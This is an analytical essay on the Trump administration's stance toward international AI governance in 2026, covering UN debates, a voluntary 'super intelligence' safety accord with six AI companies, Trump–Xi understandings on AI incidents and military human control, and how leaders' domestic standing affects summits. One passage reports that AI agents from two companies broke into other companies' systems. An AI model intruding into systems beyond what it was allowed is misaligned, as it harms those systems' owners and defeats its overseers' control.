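The administration's officials have made a more serious case than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests, based on a fear of concentrated power. An international body that could stop a dangerous model would need authority over what may be the most important technology of the century. Voters could not remove it, and many of the governments running it would be dictatorships. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". A year later he said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took his message to be that the UN would not dictate American policy.

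He and Trump also argue that caution has downsides. If AI brings gains on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, as Trump says, delaying it will leave some people poorer or sicker than they would otherwise be. Rules written early, by people who expect a catastrophe, might be wrong and hard to undo. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Common Dreams.

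China makes the argument stronger. Just before Kratsios spoke in 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council that the UN should play the central role in governing AI. He also called on governments to reject "decoupling" and eliminate "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly referring to American controls on chip exports. The Americans therefore had good reason to think Beijing would use a global forum to attack the main advantage they were trying to protect. They also doubt that China would keep to limits that American companies would find harder to evade, because courts and the press scrutinize those companies more closely.

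Lastly, the administration distrusts international bodies and expects modest texts to lead to broader governance. Kratsios warned in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. This fear has some basis. Arnold & Porter's lawyers told clients that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. They were writing about Trump's accord with AI companies, but the same could happen with a summit declaration.

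CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's position to its plan to export American AI and standards, and to its scepticism about large-scale risks. If the administration expects exports to spread American standards, it has less need to negotiate them with other countries.

### What critics reply

The argument about centralised control applies poorly to most of the texts the United States has faced. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which can stop a company from doing anything. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described the dialogue's aim as aligning rules to help build safe and trustworthy systems. Some governments did want more, however. In the same debate, Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's wanted a global one to limit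 the power of a few countries and companies. Kratsios had a sound basis for rejecting those proposals but a weaker one for treating discussion of them as a threat.

Some of the companies disagree with him about innovation. At the same 2026 meeting where Kratsios opposed global governance, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council to support international cooperation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Bangkok that "common sense standards" give people confidence in the technology and so help build the economy. These companies have their own interests, since established firms can often afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. Still, they would bear much of the cost of the rules they are asking for, which makes it harder to argue that any shared standard would ruin them.

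Competition with China can also be a reason to join negotiations. When Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow global regulation, Xi had spent the year offering developing countries help with AI and proposing an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If the United States stays out, it can't prevent China from shaping the agreements other countries write. The United States might do better to negotiate while it still leads, although that depends on China accepting terms that preserve the American lead, and Ma's speech suggests it wouldn't.

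The most difficult objection is that Kratsios's advice, that each country should regulate for its own people, works poorly when harm crosses borders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. Norway has no authority over how a Californian company trains a model. A Norwegian worried about that model needs either American rules or an agreement with the United States, and the administration has offered foreigners neither.

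The administration has a strong case against a powerful global regulator and a fairly strong one against letting a UN forum discuss chip controls. Its case against voluntary safety wording is much weaker, particularly since Trump has signed some himself.

### Evidence that Trump is not simply a spoiler

Trump signed that wording in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, a week after his General Assembly speech. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. They name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and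 promise to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process.

The accord's safety language is stronger than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. It covers nearly the same dangers as Bletchley, and its promise to monitor models during training addresses something governments at Bletchley had put off. But nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".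 The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Trump also had political reasons to sign. A Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, and that 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. An accord without enforcement let him respond to people who wanted guardrails without slowing the companies down. He may have meant it too, but signing required so little of him that we can't tell from it how much he cares.

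A year earlier, on 23 September 2025, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking whether states comply. Trump hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. He made this proposal the day before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because Trump's proposal would use AI to enforce a weapons treaty without placing AI itself under international control. Still, the proposal suggests that he did not oppose every international safety measure.

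Trump's remarks about AI are mixed. He has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", and in September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press (2026). But he also told the General Assembly that "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. In Shenzhen he described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed managing. The American centre for AI testing and standards gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which suggests limited concern.

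### What Trump objects to

Trump does not oppose all safety measures, since he signed the accord. Nor does he oppose all multilateral texts, since his government endorsed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to the IMF statement. Opposition to binding rules explains more of his record, as he has not backed any new binding rule for frontier models, at home or abroad. But it does not explain why his government refused to sign the Paris text, which was not binding.

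The administration's record fits best with an objection to foreign or international authority over American AI. This would explain why it refused the Paris statement, which supported international governance, but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did not. The accord gives foreigners no role, and Trump's understandings with Xi leave each president in charge of his own country. The demand for the name "super intelligence" is the exception, because the old name gave nobody any authority. That demand was meant to promote the technology, and perhaps to show that other governments would go along with Trump.

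On this reading, Trump is a spoiler of international oversight but largely indifferent to safety wording that comes without it. It is much less certain whether he would accept binding rules made in Washington. The accord allows them, and Kratsios has said that Congress will regulate, but Trump's promise not to "stifle" the industry suggests he might resist. A good test would be an international text that asked each government to require at home what the six companies have already promised, because it would force him to refuse either the international setting or the legal obligation, a choice he has not yet had to make.

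### Trump and his officials

This reading relies partly on what officials did in Trump's name, and it is often unclear how closely he directed them. Kratsios said in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and Trump used much the same words a year later. The next day Kratsios quoted Trump to the Security Council as his authority. Trump may have set the policy in private from the start, or he may have adopted a position that his adviser had written. Trump has now stated the policy twice himself, so its origin makes little difference to how other governments should treat it, but the origin could matter a good deal if Kratsios left.

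The demand in Bangkok is harder to attribute to Trump. He had ordered the new name only for the executive branch, which does not issue IMF statements, and had expressed just a hope that the rest of the world would follow. Browne told Reuters that Trump had been "really clear" about the term, which shows that she thought she was carrying out his wishes, but not that he had told anyone to hold up an economic statement over it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not attend the meetings. Officials who had recently read that users of the old term were "THE ENEMY" may well have decided for themselves to insist on the new one.

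No public evidence connects Trump personally with the wording that American negotiators tried to cut from the G20 text. The two delegates described what negotiators did in a closed meeting, and the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Other governments can still reasonably hold him responsible for the result, because the narrow agenda suits his known priorities and he could have reversed it.

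## Agreements between two leaders: Trump and Xi

Trump met Xi Jinping three times in 2026, while his officials were disputing single words in multilateral texts. Each meeting produced some understanding about AI, and the two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. These understandings don't conflict with Trump's objection to foreign authority over American AI, but that objection doesn't explain why he seems to like them.

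### What a bilateral agreement offers a leader

The most obvious attraction of an agreement between two leaders is the credit each can claim. A leader who endorses a declaration along with ninety others gets little attention for it, whereas at a summit of two, only two leaders share the attention. Bessent counted the military AI understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. At the start of their meeting during the trip, Xi told Trump that his efforts would "go down in history", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

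The two presidents also keep control of the wording, mainly by not agreeing on a shared text. Each government publishes its own account, so in September the White House could write "super intelligence" while Beijing kept writing "AI". The following month, the IMF's members had to produce a single statement, and the same American demand about wording led to a phrase that neither side had asked for.

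Neither government can be outvoted in a dialogue between two, and the dialogue stops when one of them loses interest. The Trump administration does accept some standing bodies. In May it set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment with China, as *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (The White House, 2026) announced. But these boards have only two members, so they don't resemble the start of a world government.

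A bilateral summit also covers many subjects at once, whereas a host such as Macron had only AI to bargain about. In May China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year. Putnam used the term "synergistic linkage" for cases where a concession on one issue creates domestic support for a deal on another that could not have passed alone. A president might, for example, accept an exchange of testing methods that his security officials disliked if soybean sales came with it. There is no public evidence that Trump or Xi has made such a trade over AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and suggested starting there to build trust. Linking issues also means that a quarrel over chips or tariffs could stop the AI talks.

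An agreement between Trump and Xi can achieve a lot because their two countries build most of the leading models. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that no other country was close. The report was for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. If Trump is right, ninety other endorsements would add little to Xi's.

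### What each government put on record

The table separates what both governments announced from what only one announced. It includes the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024.

| Meeting | Announced by both governments | Announced by one government | Described only in interviews or remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
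| Beijing, May 2026 | – | China: a planned AI dialogue | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI incident channel; an AI dialogue | US: agreement on the name "super intelligence" | Trump: no "brakes" on AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | – | China: Xi's call to keep AI under human control | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The American fact sheet covers beef, poultry, rare earths and Iran, but does not mention AI. Yet Beijing confirmed the planned dialogue, and by July the Washington Examiner was reporting that the presidents had agreed in May to start talks on AI between their governments, the first under Trump. The White House may have thought that talks about AI risk did not belong in a document addressed to farmers and factory workers. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*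 (2026) noted that Chinese statements, in turn, did not affirm two agreements that the White House claimed, on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons. When an item appears in only one side's account, outsiders can't easily tell whether the other side rejected it or just preferred not to advertise it.

The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026) reported that Xi came to Washington on 24 September and urged Trump to help keep AI under "human control". Two days later, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China called the new talks an AI dialogue in its list of outcomes. Trump said the same day that the United States would not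 be "putting on brakes". The incident channel is compatible with that, because warning another government about an accident doesn't require either country to slow down.

Neither government said much in September about what the dialogue would discuss. In a speech to an American audience on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, the Trump administration will be discussing with China a subject that was missing from both the Paris and New Delhi texts. But Bessent was describing an American expectation.

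The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and left the weakest record. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general appeal for human control and for coordination against safety risks, and does not say that Trump agreed. Bessent made his claim about military decisions on television the next day, and no written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

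In the same interview, Bessent first described the understanding as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The second would let that gun fire on its own and let a swarm of drones choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Neither military would have to change much under the second version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action or how to monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime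 pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation. They would then have little control over most of the decisions in which they were involved.

Trump's remarks were broader and vaguer. He said he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Frudd quotes him as saying that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On the same trip he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist" regulation, a term that presumably did not cover rules he and Xi worked out between themselves.

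In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint four-point declaration that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, though the leaders could have used it to repeat the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and extend it to Russia.

### The comparison with Biden's understanding

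The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima was narrower than what Bessent described after Shenzhen, but clearer. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which they agreed should stay under human control, and both governments published it. The United States gave up nothing, since its 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human involved in such decisions, and it gained a public statement of the same position from China.

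If Bessent's first version is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding includes the Lima one, because using a nuclear weapon is a military decision. That version would also go beyond earlier American policy on conventional weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not rule out weapons that select their own targets. Frudd also reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Hegseth's plan fits the second version better.

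Biden's record also shows that a dialogue agreed by two leaders can stall. He and Xi agreed on AI talks at their summit in California in November 2023, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed, although both presidents were still in office and met again in Lima. If Trump's dialogue includes two proper working sessions, it will have gone further than Biden's.

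### Xi's own agenda

Xi has organized far more AI diplomacy than Trump, and his stated aims depend partly on the audience. He has talked about risk and human control with Trump, but has put more emphasis on access with larger groups. In July 2025 his premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the plan himself at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, describing AI as a public good for the international community.

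He returned to this theme in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to The Daily Jagran, he said that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also encouraged governments to use open-source models. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South.

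China also hosted APEC in 2026, so Xi could address business leaders and heads of government in Shenzhen as host. On 18 November, hours before Trump landed, he called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy, according to Stan (2026) in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. Trump had promised in May to support China as host of APEC, and Xi had promised to support the American G20 in return, an easy exchange because each wanted the other to attend.

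Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, two months before the Shanghai conference. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators have argued that Washington asked for the talks because the Shanghai partnerships made it fear losing the race. The partnerships may have made the Americans keener, but they can't have been the original reason.

Xi's interest in Trump personally seems to be more about trade and chips than AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Xi was trying to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. A Financial Times analysis summarised in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Κίνα* (2026) adds that he wants to exploit differences between Trump and the American national security establishment. These are outsiders' readings of his motives. Xi himself says he wants "strategic stability"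 and calls diplomacy between heads of state irreplaceable.

### Why voters may trust a hawk who cooperates

Trump may also have an advantage at home that Biden lacked. The phrase "only Nixon could go to China" expresses the idea that hawks can make peace more safely. It refers to Richard Nixon, who built his career on opposing communism and then visited Mao's China in 1972. A hawk here is a leader whom voters know as a sceptic of cooperation, whatever position the leader takes in a particular negotiation.

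Part of the explanation is that voters learn something from who proposes a policy. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi developed this argument in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose voters think there is a 50 percent chance that limits on AI are needed. A dove would propose limits whenever they were needed, and 60 percent of the time when they weren't. After a dove proposes them, voters should put the chance that they are needed at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63 percent. A hawk would propose limits half the time when they were needed, and 5 percent of the time when they weren't. After a hawk proposes them, voters should put the chance at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025), or about 91 percent. The hawk is more persuasive because hawks rarely propose limits when they aren't needed.

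Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) focuses more on what happens when an overture fails. In his model, two rival states would both gain from cooperation, but neither can be sure that the other won't exploit it. Voters choose between a hawk and a dove after seeing how the rival responds. If the rival cheats, they conclude that it is hostile and that they need a hawk. A dove who made the overture is then at serious risk of losing office, while a hawk who made it is still the kind of leader voters want.

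This changes how much risk each leader should accept. Suppose successful cooperation is worth 2 to either leader, and failure is worth −4 to a dove but only −1 to a hawk. The dove should try only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, and the hawk if it is above one-third. But hawks usually value cooperation less. If success were worth only 0.5 to the hawk, the hawk would need the same two-thirds chance as the dove, despite the political protection. The protection therefore matters most for moderate hawks, who are trusted to be tough but would still like a deal.

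Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks looked for this advantage among voters in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In survey experiments, they asked Americans to judge an imaginary president, described as either a hawk or a dove, who either sought reconciliation with a foreign rival or did not. Since a hawk could be more popular than a dove for other reasons, the useful comparison is how much approval each gains or loses by being conciliatory. Hawks had an advantage by this measure. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage persisted whether the effort succeeded or failed, which is more than Schultz's argument about failure would suggest.

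Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Schultz studied arms control in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), combining survey evidence with the politics of treaty approval. They argue that a dove can win support too, but has to make extra concessions, which are the "premium" of the title. Voters who doubt a dove's judgement look for reassurance from hawkish politicians, who can ask for something in return, typically higher defence spending.

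Senate votes roughly fit the argument. The Senate approved Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 in 1988. It never voted on SALT II, Jimmy Carter's strategic arms treaty. It approved Barack Obama's New START treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason Carter's treaty failed, and Nixon also backed new weapons programmes to win support, so these four cases can't show how large the premium is.

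### Whether the theory fits Trump on AI

Trump seems likely to benefit from the hawk's advantage on AI regulation. He has called safety concerns a hoax, so sceptical voters have some reason to listen when he says that he and Xi want guardrails. Democrats are also badly placed to attack him for it. VOA reported that one of them, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, responded to a warning about superintelligence in November by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Republicans would probably have been more suspicious if a Democratic president had reached the same understandings with Xi.

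Trump's liking for deals weakens the argument. A hawk's support persuades voters only if they believe he would refuse an unnecessary agreement. Suppose that Trump, in the example above, would accept limits 50 percent of the time when they were needed, but also 40 percent of the time when they weren't, because he enjoys summits. His support would then raise voters' estimate of the chance that limits are needed only from 50 to about 56 percent, less than the dove's support did.

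It is also doubtful that Trump still counts as a hawk on China. He calls Xi "my friend", and his government lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. The pressure for a harder line now comes from Congress and parts of his own administration. If the Financial Times analysis is right, Xi has noticed this and has a reason to help Trump against rivals who would treat China worse. In that case Trump has the advantage with Xi that the earlier theory gave to a dove with hawkish opponents at home. He could be a hawk on regulation and nearly a dove on China, and the two issues may matter to different voters.

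Trump has not yet needed much help from his reputation. Most Americans already want stricter guardrails, and none of his understandings with Xi required a vote, money or any visible sacrifice by a company. Biden, who had no such reputation, reached the Lima understanding without much domestic trouble. Trump's reputation would matter more if he asked Congress to approve a major concession, such as allowing inspections of American data centres in return for inspections of Chinese ones. Researchers could also use the Mattes and Weeks design to study an AI agreement, varying the president's past statements on AI and on China separately. For now, the theory gives a plausible reason to expect that Trump could win support for a serious agreement, but the 2026 record doesn't test it.

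### The dependence on two people

In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", the two countries were "never going to have a problem", Ng reports. He meant it as a compliment, but it also points to the main weakness of what they have agreed: it rests on little more than their friendship, which a successor to either would not inherit. Xi has no term limit, but the agreement needs both of them, and Trump must leave office in January 2029.

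The friendship also has less influence than it appears to while both are in office. Xi greeted Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport, and Ng reports that Xi had not met any other foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012. Yet three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Xi cannot count on personal diplomacy to reverse this and is betting instead that Trump will enforce the rules gently and hold back further ones. Good relations between the presidents probably kept the dispute from wrecking the summit, but they did not settle it.

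An understanding between two leaders can outlast their time in power. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum creating a direct communications link. Within sixteen months John F. Kennedy had been assassinated and the Soviet leadership had removed Nikita Khrushchev, but operators went on testing the line, and both governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The link needed only equipment, trained staff and a routine, and it remained useful to people who distrusted each other. But such a line is of little use if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

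Several steps would make the 2026 understandings less dependent on Trump and Xi:

- The two governments could publish one sentence on military AI in both languages. At present a successor, or a general, can choose between Bessent's two versions and Xi's more general one.
- They could define a "major" military operation and a "serious" AI incident. An official who has to guess whether an accident qualifies will tend to wait for permission from above, which defeats the purpose of an incident channel.
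- Each could name an office to run the channel, with authority to use it without asking the president, and test it on fixed dates.
- Each could write the military understanding into its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the American military's use of AI, but Congress has not passed them. China would need an equivalent order to its armed forces, ideally a public one.
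- They could keep the AI talks going when trade talks fail. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a dialogue that stops whenever tariffs rise will not be there in the crisis it is meant for.

The incident channel has the best chance of lasting, because officials can run it whatever their presidents think of each other. The understanding on military AI has the worst chance, because the only record of it so far is one minister's description. The presidents could easily put it in writing at the Miami summit, and Patrick reported in July that the Americans saw the G20 as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi. But tariff cuts and the truce were left unresolved at Shenzhen, so AI will have to compete with them for the presidents' time.

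## Domestic standing and time left in office

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen sixteen days after the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. One common view is that a president whom voters have just punished can't deliver much abroad. Another is that he has more reason to go abroad, because he can still succeed there. Both views are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about AI agreements.

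### What each view predicts

Putnam called the goodwill a leader enjoys at home "all-purpose glue" for a supporting coalition. In an example he borrowed, some members of the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, went along with a profit-sharing plan because their leader, Walter Reuther, wanted it, though they neither understood nor agreed with it. Legislators with no opinion on testing AI models might follow a popular prime minister in the same way. A popular leader also can't easily claim that a concession would be rejected at home. Foreign governments should therefore want their counterpart to be popular, and Putnam expected leaders to help each other look good at home. Governments that doubt a leader can deliver will value the leader's promises less and ask for more in return.

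The second view was common in South Korea after President Yoon Suk Yeol's party lost the parliamentary election of April 2024. *Yoon's Next Three Long Years* (Lee, 2024) quotes Mason Richey, a professor in Seoul, who expected that a lame-duck Yoon would be tempted to focus on foreign policy, where he would keep his legal powers. An opposition majority that can block a president's tax reform can't easily stop him from hosting a summit.

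If the first view is right, popular leaders should start more negotiations, agree to more demanding terms (including some that need laws or money) and keep their promises. If the second is right, unpopular leaders should start more negotiations, prefer texts that need nobody's approval and often fail to follow through.

These predictions can all be true at once. Suppose a popular leader attempts an agreement in 30 percent of years and completes 80 percent of those attempts, while an unpopular leader attempts one in 60 percent of years and completes 40 percent. Both would complete an agreement in 24 percent of years. Someone who counted only finished agreements would wrongly conclude that standing at home made no difference.

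### Six leaders compared

The best available figures come from different pollsters. Ipsos' *Political Monitor* (2023) surveyed British adults from 1 to 8 November 2023, a period that included the Bletchley summit. The Korea Times' *Yoon's approval rating sinks to lowest point since taking office* (2024) reported that Yoon had fallen three points to 21 percent at the end of May, so he was at 24 percent in the week of the Seoul summit. Trump's rating comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended three days before he met Xi, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump approval holds near career low at 32%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). Burnham's comes from Ipsos' *Political Pulse* (2026). For Macron and Modi, the table uses votes cast in 2024, as published by the French Interior Ministry and India's Election Commission. Seat numbers come from official election results. Months left in office are counted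 to the legal end of the term or the last date for an election.

| Leader and occasion | Public support | Legislature | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Bletchley, November 2023 | 21% satisfied, 66% dissatisfied | Majority (365 of 650 seats won in 2019) | 15 at most; 8 in the event |
| Yoon, Seoul, May 2024 | 24% approve | Opposition majority | 36; no second term allowed |
| Macron, Paris, February 2025 | 20% of the first-round vote for his alliance | No majority (about 160 of 577 seats) | 27; no third consecutive term allowed |
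| Modi, New Delhi, February 2026 | 37% of the vote for his party | Coalition majority (293 of 543 seats) | About 39 |
| Trump, Shenzhen, November 2026 | 32% approve | Republican until January 2027, then Democratic | 26; no third term allowed |
| Burnham, G20 proposal, November 2026 | 41% favourable, 34% unfavourable | Majority (411 of 650 seats won in 2024) | About 32 |

Sunak and Yoon had the lowest poll ratings in the table (Macron's 20 percent is a vote share, not a rating), yet they hosted the summits with the strongest safety language. Modi had a working majority and more time left in office than any of the others, but his summit's declaration had no such language. This weakens the view that strong leaders deliver agreements, but doesn't refute it. Leaders need political strength to hold a coalition together behind burdensome commitments, and these declarations imposed very little burden.

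Of the summit hosts, only Sunak was clearly in trouble at home when he began, which is evidence against the view that weak leaders look abroad. Yoon and Macron had both taken on their summits by November 2023, before they lost their elections in 2024. Trump agreed to AI talks with Xi in May 2026, six months before the midterms. The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* noted before Bletchley that Sunak was widely expected to lose office the next year, and relayed a Times journalist's view that "raw politics" was among his aims. Biden, Macron, Justin Trudeau of Canada and Olaf Scholz of Germany all stayed away. They may have seen little point in supporting a prime minister who would soon be gone, though Politico's explanation was that the Americans and Europeans found his summit a distraction from their own plans.

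Burnham is more popular than his party. A YouGov survey of 2,301 adults in November 2026 found 49 percent favourable to him, the highest figure for a sitting prime minister since May 2020, according to UKNIP's *Labour Approval at 28% Under Burnham, YouGov Says*. But Labour had only 25 percent of voting intentions, three points ahead of both the Conservatives and Reform UK. Like Sunak, Burnham became prime minister without winning a general election, and 52 percent of respondents in a Survation poll thought a new prime minister should always call an early one, according to LabourList's *Burnham has higher approval than Starmer, but lags behind Badenoch* (2026). He had already ruled out a snap election. He first said there would be no election until 2029, and has since said there will be none in 2027, according to the aggregator Head Topics' *Badenoch Polls Rise as Tories Close Gap on Labour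 Amid Election Speculation*. If he keeps to the latter, he will not be campaigning while Britain chairs the G20.

Six cases can't show that domestic standing causes anything. All six leaders held a summit or made a proposal, so there is no comparison with leaders who did neither. Many leaders of rich democracies were unpopular in these years, so a random selection of them might well have looked similar. The two summits with the strongest texts were also the earliest, so the year, rather than the host, may explain why those texts were stronger. The leaders also wanted different things, which probably matters more than their ratings.

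The polls also asked different questions, so Burnham's 41 percent favourable rating is not directly comparable with the 21 percent who were satisfied with Sunak. Ipsos found in August 2026 that only 29 percent were satisfied with Burnham's performance, although four in ten had no opinion yet and half said they liked him, according to LBC's *Labour now 'more popular than Reform'*.

There is little sign that hosting or attending a summit made any of these leaders more popular. Daum's *Yoon's approval rating hits historic low following long-awaited press conference* reported that Yoon was at 24 percent in early May 2024, the lowest rating at the two-year mark for any South Korean president elected since democracy returned in 1987. He was still at 24 percent in the week of the summit and at 21 percent a week later. Stanton's *How Donald Trump's approval rating has changed three weeks after midterms*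 (2026) shows Trump's average approval slipping from 39.1 percent on 5 November 2026 to 37.9 percent on 24 November, five days after Shenzhen. Many other things affected these ratings. Trump's main problem was the cost of living, which an understanding about military AI does not reduce. Only 21 percent approved of his record on it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump approval holds at 32%, near lowest of his career* (2026). A leader who wants foreign success to help at home would do better with trade. The consultant George Chen told Ng that a farm deal with China could help Trump politically after the midterm losses, particularly in agricultural states.

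### When domestic politics interrupted

The Seoul summit is the clearest case in which both hosts had little time left in office. On 21 May 2024, Yoon and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video, at which ten countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity. Ministers met in person the next day, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement that included a promise to identify thresholds for severe risk. That same day, Sunak called a general election for 4 July, which he lost heavily.

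Sunak called the election too late to affect what governments agreed in Seoul, but the election did affect who would follow up on the agreement. Proposals on thresholds were due before the Paris summit, and Sunak, who had started the summit series, left office seven months before it. He could not have forced Macron to put thresholds on the agenda, but he would have had more reason than his successor to complain about their absence.

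Yoon lasted longer than Sunak, but the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, about two years before his term was due to end. His approval had reached a record low of 17 percent by 8 November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Approval Rating Hits 17%, Sets Another Record Low*. He declared martial law on the night of 3 December, and the National Assembly voted within hours to end it. Lee had pointed out in April that the opposition parties' 192 seats were not enough to impeach Yoon, which required two-thirds of the 300 members. On 14 December, 204 members voted to impeach him, including at least twelve from his own party.

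South Korea's work on AI continued after Yoon's fall. The country had opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024, six days before he declared martial law. On 26 December, while Yoon was suspended from office, the opposition-controlled Assembly passed a general law on AI. The case gives little support to the idea that a weak leader's promises lapse. Yoon's weakness seems to have mattered less than the fact that officials were already doing the work and the opposition did not oppose it.

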